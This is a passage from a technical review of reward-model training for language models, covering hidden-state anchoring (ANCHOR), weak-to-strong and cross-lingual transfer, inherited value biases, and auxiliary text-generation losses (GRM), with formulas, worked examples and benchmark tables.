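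$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda\big(D^\ell(x,y^a) + D^\ell(x,y^b)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the preference loss, $y^a$ and $y^b$ are the two answers and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With Le and colleagues' preferred value of $10^{-4}$, the penalty here would be only 0.000006. If every movement were 100 times larger, it would be 10,000 times larger, or 0.06. The right value of $\lambda$ therefore depends on the scale of a model's hidden states, and a developer should check it again after changing the base model.

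The penalty applies only to the training texts, but in the earlier example that would be enough. A strong penalty on the prose feature would keep $b_1$ near 1, so the head's weight would have to rise to about 2, and the numbered correction would also score about 2. In a real network, the hidden states of unfamiliar answers also change, and the penalty limits those changes only indirectly.

The standard version anchors the last layer, which feeds the reward head. Another version averages the distances at two earlier layers, halfway and three-quarters of the way through the network, and leaves the last layers freer to adapt. Anchoring the last layer gave higher accuracy in eight of nine comparisons, though some of the differences were small. In one timed run, the extra pass through the frozen copy lengthened training by about 14%. The developer discards the copy after training, so scoring takes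 no extra time.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Le and colleagues tested ANCHOR on weak-to-strong generalisation, a setting that stands in for a future in which people can't reliably judge the answers of more capable models. A small reward model, the teacher, learns from half of the labelled pairs. It then labels the other half, and a larger model, the student, learns from those labels alone. The teachers had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the students had 8 billion. All the models came from the Llama and Qwen families.

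The teacher's label is a probability $q$ that the first answer is better. If the student's probability is $p$, its preference loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p).$$

With $q = 0.8$ and a student gap of 1, so that $p = 0.731$, the loss is 0.513. It is lowest, at 0.500, when $p$ is also 0.8. The student therefore learns to match the teacher's confidence as well as its preferences, including the mistaken ones.

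The tests used three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. Each student trained on one dataset and was tested on all three with the same aim. The helpfulness datasets, for example, differ in both length and labelling. The average preferred answer has 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, the helpfulness pairs that Bai and colleagues collected. Several annotators graded the HelpSteer3 pairs, whereas UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4. Because the datasets differ in so many ways at once, the results don't show how anchoring affects a single withheld combination.

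Three scores compare the student's accuracy, $A_m$, with the teacher's, $A_w$. For a source dataset $S$ and a different target dataset $T$, they are

$$\text{WRG} = A_m(S) - A_w(S),$$

$$\text{AOG} = A_m(T) - A_w(T),$$

$$\text{NTS} = \text{AOG} - \max\big(0,\ A_w(S) - A_m(S)\big).$$

Weak-to-Strong Raw Gain (WRG) is the student's gain on the source dataset, and Absolute OOD Gain (AOG) is its gain on the target. The Net Transfer Score (NTS) is the gain on the target minus any loss on the source.

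When the source was HelpSteer3, the Llama teacher scored 74.03% on HelpSteer3 and 52.96% on Anthropic Helpful. The anchored student scored 77.60% and 61.15%, giving it a WRG of 3.57 and an AOG and NTS of 8.19 each. A student trained with an added loss that encourages confident predictions scored 71.91% and 61.02%. Its AOG was 8.06, but its NTS was only 5.94 because it scored 2.12 points lower than the teacher on HelpSteer3.

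### How well anchoring worked

ANCHOR had the best or joint-best score in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other methods. This count overstates its advantage. The anchored students never did worse than their teachers on the source dataset, so their AOG and NTS were always equal, and every transfer result counts twice. NTS, the net score, also penalises SEAM, which often transferred well but lost accuracy on the source. By plain accuracy on the target datasets, ANCHOR was best in 11 of 24 cases and SEAM in 7.

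Anchoring raised average accuracy by a modest 1.1 points on the source datasets and 0.9 points on the target datasets, compared with naive training, which uses the teacher's labels without a penalty. On the target datasets, the anchored students were on average 0.23 points less accurate than 8-billion-parameter models trained on the source's original labels, and 5.45 points less accurate than models trained on the target's own labels, so most of the remaining gap comes from the change of dataset. Some of the anchored students' advantage over naive training may come from copying fewer of the teacher's mistakes, so the gain might be smaller for a reward model trained directly on human labels.

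Le and colleagues also tested whether simpler limits on training would work as well. The table shows percentage-point gains over the teacher for Llama models trained on HelpSteer3.

| Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Keeping 75% of the weight change | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| LoRA with rank 8 instead of 16 | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
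| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Weight penalty | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| ANCHOR | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

All of these methods transferred better than naive training. The weight penalty did best on UltraFeedback, and ANCHOR did best on the other two datasets. But moving the weights closer to the base model did not always help. Keeping only half of the weight change reduced accuracy on HelpSteer3 to about 57%, perhaps because the reward head no longer suited the hidden states.

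Too strong a penalty also hurt accuracy. Le and colleagues tried $\lambda$ at $10^{-2}$, $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-4}$, and the weakest penalty had the best or joint-best accuracy on every test. An even weaker one might do better. The strongest penalty kept the hidden states closest to the base model, as measured by CKA and CCA (which compare how similarly two networks arrange the same texts), but it didn't produce the most accurate reward model.

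Le and colleagues also tested whether the hidden states had kept useful information. They froze the Llama reward models trained on HelpSteer3 and fitted a new linear classifier to each, using HelpSteer3's original labels. The anchored model's classifier was more accurate than the naive model's by 4.1 points on HelpSteer3, 4.9 points on Anthropic Helpful and 0.9 points on UltraFeedback. This supports the explanation that anchoring preserves information about preferences, at least for the first two datasets.

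Anchoring failed for one pair of datasets. When Qwen models were trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, the teacher scored 59.43%, the naive student 59.39% and the anchored student 56.82%. A large model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scored 58.40%, also below the small teacher, so the teacher's mistakes don't explain the failure. Using LoRA with a lower rank, stopping early and keeping less of the weight change all did worse than naive training. The strongest anchor lowered accuracy to 54.31%. Staying close to the base model seems to be part of the problem for this shift.

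### Transfer between languages

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected 86,000 English preference pairs and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a separate reward model on each version, then tested the models on translations of RewardBench. On average, the model trained on English was 2.6 to 6.0 points more accurate than the one trained on the test language, depending on the language and the base model. There were exceptions, such as Chinese chat, where the English model was 14.0 points less accurate with Llama and 11.1 points less accurate with Qwen.

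They attribute the English models' advantage to closeness to the base model. To measure it, they took the final hidden states of one passage in five languages, stacked them as the rows of a matrix and computed its singular values, which show how much the rows vary in different directions. The measure is the largest singular value's share of the total:

$$f = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \dots + \sigma_5}.$$

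$f$ is 1 if the five hidden states all point the same way, and 0.2 if they are perpendicular and equally long. With singular values of 8, 4, 4, 2 and 2, it is 0.4. The English reward models had values closest to the base model's, while the Korean ones moved furthest from it, towards representing all five languages alike. The non-English Llama models moved further in this direction than the Qwen ones and also lost more accuracy relative to the English models.

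This correlation doesn't show that closeness caused the better transfer. Machine translation could have lowered the quality of the non-English training pairs, which might have both distorted the hidden states and reduced accuracy. The English model's largest advantages were on reasoning, where a mistranslated step could make a correct solution wrong. The measure is also indirect, because two networks can have the same value of $f$ and quite different hidden states.

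Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, offer another explanation. They used reward models trained in one language to improve language models in another. The results were sometimes better than with a reward model trained in the same language, including on summaries that people had rated in six languages without relying on machine translation. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model learns shortcuts specific to its training language, such as favouring certain words. A policy that writes in another language rarely uses those words, so it is less able to exploit the shortcuts than one that writes in the same language.

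To test this, they predicted each reward model's scores from a count of the words in a summary. The counts explained 65% of the variance when the reward model judged its own training language and 63% when it judged another. This difference fits their explanation but is too small to support it much. They also tried and failed to predict which pairs of languages would transfer well.

ANCHOR gives better evidence that staying close to the base model can improve transfer, because it changes how far the hidden states move while keeping the training pairs the same. Its failure with Qwen shows that the effect depends on the base model and the data. The language experiments test a different gap from the one in the bleach example, because a reward model trained only on English has seen no Korean preference pairs.

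### Biases inherited from the base model

The Korean result depends on the base model having learned something useful about Korean. But base models also have tendencies a developer may not want, and a penalty on movement can preserve those too. ANCHOR's formula gives every entry of the hidden state the same weight, whether it helps detect a correction or reflects an unwanted preference.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found such tendencies in ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. They then compared the scores for words about individual achievement, such as "success", with those for words about relationships, such as "friends".

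When scoring answers to positive questions, the Llama reward models ranked achievement words higher than the Gemma models did, while the Gemma models ranked relationship words higher. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma models averaged five about relationships and none about achievement, compared with 3.67 and 2.33 respectively for the Llama models. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the next-token probabilities of the Llama and Gemma base models, both before and after instruction tuning.

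They also trained their own reward models on both base models, using identical pairs and settings. The gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training, and then stopped closing. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to largely remove the difference. In a further test, reward models built on Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000 pairs.

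These biases appeared under ordinary LoRA training with no penalty for moving away from the base model, so regularisation is not their only cause, though it may make them last longer. Christian and colleagues also tested reward models that Yang and colleagues had trained with their text-generation loss, and found a striking gap between the Llama and Gemma versions after more than 630,000 pairs. However, those models were trained on different data from the others and then went through a second stage of ordinary preference training. Christian and colleagues say the regularisation could conceivably have preserved the bias, but that testing this would need more targeted experiments.

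The gap shows the base model's influence on rankings that the preference pairs do not determine. It does not measure accuracy, because questions about the greatest thing ever have no correct answer. In the bleach example, the same influence could help the reward model recognise a correction in numbered steps, but it could also make the score depend on whether the answer appeals to independence or to family.

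A developer could test for this trade-off by training two reward models from each of two base models, one with anchoring and one without, all on the same preference pairs. If anchoring raises accuracy on the withheld combination and leaves the gap in the one-word test unchanged, the objection is weak for those models. If anchoring raises accuracy but also widens the gap, the developer could add preference pairs that directly settle the value questions, then check whether the gain on the withheld combination remains.

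## Adding a text-generation loss

ANCHOR keeps hidden states near the base model's by penalising their movement. An auxiliary generation loss constrains them less directly. The developer keeps the language-model head, adds a reward head beside it, and trains the network to predict text and rank answers at the same time. The network needs hidden states that represent an answer's content to predict its words, so the generation loss should stop the preference loss from discarding that content.

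### Precedents from 2021 and 2023

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues trained Anthropic's early reward models in two stages. The first used millions of public comparisons, such as two Reddit comments with different numbers of upvotes. The second used a smaller dataset for the task of interest. The first stage could also include a second loss, the negative log-probability of the better text in each pair, weighted equally with the preference loss. The paper compares four versions of this stage.

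| First stage | Accuracy after the second stage |
|---|---|
| None | Baseline |
| Text prediction only | About the same as the baseline |
| Preference loss only | Better with few second-stage pairs, worse with many |
| Both losses | Better than all the others |

Askell and colleagues showed this for models that moved from Reddit comments to judging summaries and to picking plausible endings for a passage, and saw the same pattern on their other datasets. All four versions used both losses in the second stage, so the differences come from the first stage. More training on text prediction had no effect by itself. They suspect that the preference loss alone teaches "trivial" features, such as length and the frequency of certain tokens, and that text prediction leads the model to learn features with more linguistic content. They did not test this directly, and each transfer changed the topic,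 format and labelling together.

In the same year, OpenAI's *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) used a similar combination to train models that judge solutions to school mathematics problems. A language model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a solution counted as correct if it reached the right final answer. The verifier learned, in equal measure, to predict correctness and to predict the text of solutions. Its reward head had only two learned numbers, and it multiplied the language-model head's output for one reserved token by the first and added the second. At test time, the verifier picked the best of 100 solutions to each problem. Cobbe and colleagues call adding the text loss "a strict improvement" over the verification loss alone. The test problems came from the same source as the training problems, so this is evidence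 about familiar data.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) report a less favourable result in a later paper, *Everyone Deserves a Reward*. They trained a reward model first on general preferences, then on the preferences of one domain, such as business. They built the domain data by having ChatGPT answer each question in several roles and treating the answer from the matching role as preferred. Adding a text loss in the general stage lowered accuracy on every test set, and a weight of 1 lowered it more than a weight of 0.1.

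With a text-loss weight of 0.1 in the domain stage, the model kept much more of its accuracy on general preferences, and its average accuracy on the four domains was 82.90%, compared with 83.07% without the text loss. With a weight of 1, domain accuracy fell noticeably. This experiment tests whether a model keeps its accuracy on old preferences while learning new ones, which is a different problem from ranking a combination it has never seen.

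### Two heads on the same hidden states

The method that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), applies the idea in ordinary preference training. Yang and colleagues need no extra data, because the text loss uses the answers in the preference pairs. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}},$$

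where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ is the text-generation loss and $\alpha$ is its weight, usually 0.01.

If the bleach pair has a score gap of 1, its Bradley–Terry loss is 0.313. If the warning has 60 tokens with an average log-probability of −1, its total log-probability is −60. In the form that Yang and colleagues prefer, with $\beta = 0.1$, the text loss is then $-\log\sigma(0.1 \times -60) = 6.002$. The full loss is $0.99 \times 0.313 + 0.01 \times 6.002 = 0.370$, and about a sixth of it comes from predicting the warning's words.

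The two heads train the model through different positions in the answer. The reward head sends its signal through the last token's hidden state. The language-model head sends a signal through the hidden state before every answer token, which is used to predict that token. If the score comes from an end marker, no token follows it, so the text loss affects that hidden state only indirectly, through shared weights and earlier hidden states.

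A developer who only wants scores can remove the language-model head after training, so the method adds computation to training but not to scoring.

### The adversarial policy

Yang and colleagues derive the text loss from a problem in which the reward model faces an adversary. The adversary is a policy, $\pi$, that looks for answers with high scores while staying near a reference model. Training should fit the preference pairs and leave this policy as little to gain as possible:

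$$\min_\theta \Big\{ \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(\theta) + \gamma \max_\pi J(\theta,\pi) \Big\},$$

$$J(\theta,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the reference model's, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the adversary. The best policy for the adversary has a known formula:

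$$\pi^*_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_\theta(x)}.$$

$Z_\theta(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over every possible answer, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the formula gives the score in terms of the policy:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z_\theta(x).$$

Putting the expression into the Bradley–Terry loss cancels $Z_\theta(x)$ and leaves the DPO loss, so at this point the DPO term is just the preference loss rewritten. The SFT term comes from the adversary, whose best result is $\beta \log Z_\theta(x)$. If the preferred answers have an average score of 0, this equals the average of $-\beta\log\big(\pi^*_\theta(y^+ \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)\big)$ over those answers. Because the reference model is fixed, minimising this average is equivalent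 to minimising the SFT loss of $\pi^*_\theta$.

An invented example shows why that would be useful. Let $\beta = 1$ and suppose only three answers to the bleach question are possible. The numbered half-cup answer never occurred in training, and the reward model wrongly scores it 2.

| Answer | Reference probability | Score | Adversary's probability | Adversary's probability if the third score were −1 |
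|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.6 | 0 | 0.414 | 0.803 |
| Half cup, prose | 0.3 | −1 | 0.076 | 0.148 |
| Half cup, numbered | 0.1 | 2 | 0.510 | 0.049 |

The SFT loss on the warning is $-\log 0.414 = 0.88$. Lowering the third score to −1 would reduce the loss to 0.22. The loss therefore corrects a mistaken score on an answer that is in no training pair, because any probability the adversary gives to that answer lowers the probability of the warning.

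GRM is motivated by this derivation but does not keep the derivation's guarantee against high-scoring mistakes. Calculating $Z_\theta(x)$ is impractical because it means summing over all possible answers. Yang and colleagues therefore replace $\pi^*_\theta$, which the scores determine completely, with the probabilities from a language-model head that has its own weights. This head shares only hidden states with the reward head. In the example, the language-model head's probability for the warning does not depend on the score of 2, so correcting that score would leave the text loss unchanged.

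Yang and colleagues also tried a version meant to be closer to the derivation, which drops the language-model head and adds a term that raises the scores of preferred answers. With 40,000 pairs, it scored 69.5% on Unified-Feedback and 70.0% on HHH-Alignment, compared with 68.8% and 70.3% for an ordinary reward model. But this version also left out $Z_\theta(x)$, the part that lowers the scores of other answers, so its poor results aren't evidence against the adversarial idea.

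### Three forms of the loss

Yang and colleagues tested three versions of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$. The first is the DPO loss, with the base model as the frozen reference. The second drops the reference to save memory:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{no-ref}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{LM}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{LM}}(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{LM}}$ is the probability from the language-model head. The third is the SFT form, $-\log\sigma(\beta\log\pi_{\text{LM}}(y^+ \mid x))$, which ignores the rejected answer and is the cheapest.

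Without a reference, the second form depends heavily on answer length. Suppose a longer answer has a log-probability of −60 and a shorter one has −20. If the annotator preferred the longer answer, the expression inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (-60 + 20) = -4$, and the pressure to widen the gap is 0.982. If the annotator preferred the shorter answer, the pressure is 0.018. The loss therefore concentrates on pairs where the preferred answer is less probable, which is usually the longer one. The DPO form avoids this because the log-ratio of every answer starts at 0.

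The three forms also differ in strength at the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO form pushes up the preferred answer's log-probability with a slope that starts at 0.05 and falls to 0.005 by the time the form's gap reaches 3. The SFT form has a slope of almost 0.1 on a long answer and keeps it throughout training. Yang and colleagues suggest that SFT worked better than DPO because it comes from the adversary, whereas the DPO term comes from the preference loss. A simpler possibility is that the SFT loss was stronger. To separate these explanations, the forms would have to be compared with each at its own best weight.

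### Choosing the weight

The unusual SFT form makes the published weight misleading for a developer who uses the ordinary SFT loss. Write $S$ for the size of the preferred answer's negative log-probability. Then

$$-\log\sigma(-\beta S) = \beta S + \log\big(1 + e^{-\beta S}\big).$$

The second term disappears as $S$ grows, and the loss becomes $\beta$ times the ordinary one.

| Ordinary SFT loss, $S$ | Loss in GRM with $\beta = 0.1$ | Slope compared with the ordinary loss |
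|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.974 | 0.062 |
| 20 | 2.127 | 0.088 |
| 60 | 6.002 | 0.0998 |
| 200 | 20.000 | 0.100 |

For all but the shortest answers, $\alpha = 0.01$ with $\beta = 0.1$ therefore acts like a weight of 0.001 on the ordinary loss. This fits the results of Yang and colleagues, who also trained models with the ordinary loss at two weights.

| Text loss | Unified-Feedback, 400,000 pairs | HHH-Alignment, 400,000 pairs | Unified-Feedback, 40,000 pairs | HHH-Alignment, 40,000 pairs |
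|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM form, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 73.2% | 79.8% | 71.5% | 78.7% |
| Ordinary form, $\alpha = 0.001$ | 73.3% | 80.2% | 70.8% | 80.7% |
| Ordinary form, $\alpha = 0.005$ | 72.8% | 77.6% | 69.7% | 72.4% |

At a weight of 0.001, the ordinary loss gives nearly the same results as the GRM form. At 0.005, which corresponds to about 0.05 in the GRM form, accuracy on HHH-Alignment falls by 8.3 points with 40,000 pairs, and most of the benefit is gone. In a separate series of runs, Yang and colleagues found that weights of 0 and 0.1 both gave worse results on unfamiliar data than weights in between.

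A rough calculation shows why $\alpha = 0.1$ is too large. Suppose the preference loss is 0.5 and the preferred answer has a log-probability of −200. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the preference loss contributes 0.495 to the total and the text loss contributes 0.2. At $\alpha = 0.1$, they contribute 0.45 and 2, so the model is trained mostly to predict text. Longer answers also add more to the text loss, so a weight tuned on short answers may be too large for long ones.

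This reasoning assumes that the loss sums log-probabilities over the tokens of an answer, as the notation $\log\pi(y \mid x)$ implies. Many training programs average them instead. With an average log-probability of −1, the GRM form would have a slope of 0.052, and $\alpha = 0.01$ would act like a weight of 0.0005 on the averaged loss. A weight that small would hardly affect training, so the large effect of changing the weight suggests that the losses are sums. For a 200-token answer, a weight of 0.001 on the sum equals a weight of 0.2 on the average, so anyone copying a weight from a paper needs to know which one it applies to.

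The same question affects how to read Cheng and colleagues' results. Their formula also sums log-probabilities, over both the prompt and the answer. If their program followed this formula, their smaller weight of 0.1 was about 100 times as strong as the effective weight in GRM, which could explain why the text loss hurt their general reward models. If the program instead averaged over tokens, 0.1 would be equivalent to about 0.0005 on a sum for a 200-token text. The strengths would then be similar, and the disagreement would need another explanation.

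### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

The main tests used reward models built on Gemma-2B-it and trained on pairs from Unified-Feedback. The out-of-distribution tests were HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, a set of human judgments of chatbot answers. The table compares GRM with an ordinary reward model and three other methods. The margin loss requires a wider score gap when the preference was strong, label smoothing penalises very wide gaps, and the ensemble averages the scores of three reward models trained with different random seeds.

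| Method | Unified-Feedback, 400,000 pairs | HHH-Alignment, 400,000 pairs | MT-Bench, 400,000 pairs | Unified-Feedback, 40,000 pairs | HHH-Alignment, 40,000 pairs | MT-Bench, 40,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Margin loss | 72.0% | 75.0% | 72.6% | 69.6% | 69.8% | 71.0% |
| Label smoothing | 71.5% | 72.1% | 71.2% | 68.5% | 68.8% | 71.9% |
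| Ensemble of three | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| GRM, DPO | 73.8% | 79.2% | 73.4% | 70.2% | 71.6% | 71.3% |
| GRM, DPO without reference | 73.9% | 79.7% | 73.0% | 71.4% | 76.6% | 72.1% |
| GRM, SFT | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

With 400,000 pairs, the SFT version gained 1.1 points on familiar data, 6.4 on HHH-Alignment and 2.2 on MT-Bench. With 40,000, it gained 2.7, 8.4 and 3.9 points. The advantage was larger on unfamiliar data and with fewer pairs. With only 8,000 pairs, the SFT version also beat both the frozen and ordinary models on all three tests. The choice among the three text losses mattered little with 400,000 pairs but a lot with 40,000, where the DPO form did no better than the ensemble on HHH-Alignment.

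The largest gains are on HHH-Alignment, the smallest test, which Askell and colleagues created. It has only 221 comparisons, so each one changes accuracy by about half a point, and an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of 2.7 points. The gap between 79.2% and 79.8% is about one comparison, and the gain of 6.4 points is about 14. If GRM and the ordinary model disagreed on 30 comparisons, with GRM right on 22 and the ordinary model on 8, the standard error of that gain would be 2.4 points. With 50 disagreements, it would be 3.2. The gain is probably real, but its true size could easily be half or one and a half times what was measured. Unified-Feedback has 8,000 test pairs and a standard error of about 0.5 points, so its smaller gains are measured more precisely.

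These figures don't include variation between training runs, which the published tables don't report. They also reflect two changes, because the default GRM adds the text loss and replaces the ordinary model's linear reward head with one that has a hidden layer of 1,024 units. Setting the text loss's weight to 0 removes only that loss and keeps the larger head. Those runs did worse on unfamiliar data than runs with a moderate weight, so the larger head alone does not account for the improvement.

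In conference slides, Yang and colleagues define out-of-distribution data as having different prompts, preferred answers, rejected answers or preferences. The tests mix these changes, so they show that GRM handles a change of dataset better but don't isolate new combinations of familiar patterns.

### RewardBench and the weak cases

On RewardBench, Yang and colleagues also gave GRM a linear head, which makes the comparison with the ordinary model cleaner. They used a weight of 0.001 for this version. The figures below are averages over chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

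| Method | Gemma-2B, 400,000 pairs | Gemma-2B, 40,000 pairs | Mistral-7B, 400,000 pairs | Mistral-7B, 40,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2% | 64.5% | 76.3% | 68.2% |
| Ensemble of three | 71.0% | 65.2% | 76.6% | 69.3% |
| Linear GRM, DPO without reference | 70.2% | 61.7% | 78.3% | 77.8% |
| Linear GRM, SFT | 71.5% | 69.5% | 79.5% | 78.3% |
| Default GRM, DPO without reference | 70.2% | 66.6% | 78.0% | 78.6% |
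| Default GRM, SFT | 70.8% | 66.8% | 77.6% | 78.4% |

The linear SFT version beat the ordinary model in all four columns, by 3.2 to 10.1 points. The clearest failure was the linear Gemma model with the reference-free loss, which scored 61.7% with 40,000 pairs, compared with 64.5% for the ordinary model. Nearly all of the gap was in reasoning, where it scored 51.2%, close to chance, and the ordinary model scored 64.8%.

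Reasoning also accounts for much of GRM's success. With 40,000 pairs, the 10.1-point gain for Mistral is the average of gains of 7.0 points in chat, 1.7 in difficult chat, 6.8 in safety and 24.6 in reasoning. Reasoning scores did not always rise with more data. When the training set shrank from 400,000 pairs to 40,000, the default SFT model built on Mistral improved in reasoning from 71.2% to 78.6%, and the model with label smoothing improved from 72.3% to 79.7%, while the ordinary model fell from 69.5% to 57.9%. Ten times as much data should not make a method worse at recognising correct solutions, unless the model learns something from the extra pairs that conflicts with the test or the results vary a lot between runs. Repeating the training with several seeds would show which explanation is right.

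The gains in chat and safety are more consistent, with some exceptions. For Mistral with 400,000 pairs, the default SFT model scored 85.8% on safety, below the ordinary model's 86.7%. Scores on difficult chat, which tests whether a model rejects attractive but wrong answers, rose in every SFT run, by 1.7 to 4.6 points.

Yang and colleagues also trained all the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 700,000 pairs. This model averaged 87.0% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for FsfairX, an earlier reward model with the same base and training pairs but no text loss. GRM was 5.9 points better in reasoning and 0.8 points worse in chat. The 8B model's card on Hugging Face links to a further version, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model distilled from GRM's features. These scores are from 2024, and RewardBench 2, which has harder items, has since replaced the benchmark. Yang and colleagues lacked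 the resources to test models with more than 10 billion parameters.

### Text from outside the preference data

The text loss can use any text, so Yang and colleagues tried replacing the preferred answers with an equal number of samples from RedPajama, a public pretraining dataset of web pages, scientific papers and books.

| Text for the SFT loss | Unified-Feedback, 400,000 pairs | HHH-Alignment, 400,000 pairs | MT-Bench, 400,000 pairs | Unified-Feedback, 40,000 pairs | HHH-Alignment, 40,000 pairs | MT-Bench, 40,000 pairs |
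|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Preferred answers | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| Pretraining text | 73.0% | 79.2% | 74.3% | 70.8% | 74.5% | 72.9% |

With 400,000 pairs, the two kinds of text worked equally well. With 40,000, using the preferred answers gave a score 4.2 points higher on HHH-Alignment, a difference of about nine comparisons, and made almost no difference on MT-Bench. Developers lose little by using the preference data they already have.

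Predicting text from web pages and books produced most of the improvement, even though that text contains no information about which answers annotators preferred. Learning to imitate good answers therefore can't be the main reason the method works.

### Does the loss preserve the base model?

Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to protection against the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues described. In this explanation, the text loss keeps the hidden states useful for generating text, so the reward head works with less distorted features. The result with pretraining text supports this, but the SFT loss does not measure distance from the base model.

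Suppose the base model gives the word "damages" a probability of 0.5 at some point in the bleach warning. Before training has changed anything, the SFT loss at that point is 0.693, and its slope already pushes the probability up. The loss reaches 0 only when the probability is 1. Even without a preference loss, the network would move away from the base model and towards the wording of the preferred answers. ANCHOR's penalty, by contrast, is 0 at the start and rises with any movement. So would a penalty on the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities:

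$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \sum_v P_{\text{base}}(v) \log\frac{P_{\text{base}}(v)}{P(v)}.$$

If both models give "damages" a probability of 0.5, "harms" 0.4, and each remaining word the same probability as the other model does, the KL penalty and its gradient are both zero. The penalty would therefore preserve "harms" as an alternative, while the SFT loss would make it less likely, which might matter for paraphrases. However, the KL penalty would still allow the hidden states to change as long as the language-model head changed to match.

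Yang and colleagues report accuracies but do not report how far GRM's hidden states are from the base model's, so three other explanations remain possible. First, the text loss gives the network a training signal at every token, whereas a preference pair gives it one label, and the richer signal may itself reduce overfitting. Cobbe and colleagues found that verifiers trained to predict correctness after every token learned more slowly than those that predicted it only at the end, but eventually did better and overfitted less. Second, predicting text may teach the model about the answers in the new dataset, which would be adaptation rather than preservation. This may be why, with 40,000 pairs, using preferred answers for the text loss worked better than using pretraining text. Third, the text loss might compete with the preference loss and slow it down, which would have an effect like stopping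 training early.

Training several models on the same pairs could separate these explanations. One model would also learn to predict the preferred answers, another the rejected answers, and a third unrelated text. A fourth would use the KL penalty instead. If predicting rejected answers works as well as predicting preferred ones, the benefit does not depend on imitating good answers. If the KL penalty works as well as any text prediction, preservation is probably enough to explain the benefit. Measuring how far each model's hidden states have moved would show whether the most accurate models are also the closest to the base model. Le and colleagues found that this did not hold for their strongest penalty.

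### Text prediction before preference training

Work since GRM has trained the two tasks one after the other. GRAM (Wang et al., 2025) first learns to predict the text of answers, then learns preferences without a text loss.

Training on text prediction first doesn't always help. Cheng and colleagues compared reward models built on LLaMA-7B and on Alpaca-7B, which is LLaMA trained further on 52,000 answers written by a GPT-3 model. After general and domain training, the LLaMA-based reward model averaged 83.07% on the domains and the Alpaca-based one 80.35%. They think Alpaca had overfitted to the GPT-3 answers. GRAM's first stage used more varied text and had the model produce two different answers to each prompt, which may have prevented similar overfitting.

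### Testing the loss on a missing combination

The design with a control set and a withheld set also applies here. The tester trains two reward models on each set, one with the text-generation loss and one without it, and compares how much accuracy each method loses on corrections with numbered steps.

Suppose the ordinary models score 85% with the missing pairs in training and 70% without them. If the text loss raises these scores to 90% and 75%, the reward model is better, but leaving out the pairs still lowers its score by 15 points. If it raises them to 87% and 80%, the drop shrinks from 15 points to 7, and the model has become better at ranking the unseen combination. Existing results for GRM don't show which of these happens, because every model in a comparison lacked the same data.

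Testers who want to know whether the reward model can combine the two patterns should remove texts that contain both from the auxiliary-loss data, as well as from the preference pairs. A large sample of web pages will contain corrections followed by numbered steps, so a network trained to generate that text will have seen the combination, although without a label. Wang and colleagues' experiment with unlabelled summaries suggests that this exposure can help a great deal. Testers who only need accurate scores should keep these texts and could add more.

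## Using one network both to score and to write

After training a reward model with GRM, a developer can remove the language-model head. Other systems have to keep it because the network also writes the answers it ranks, or writes a critique of each answer before scoring it. Their developers need to know whether the network can still write after preference training.

### Direct Preference Heads

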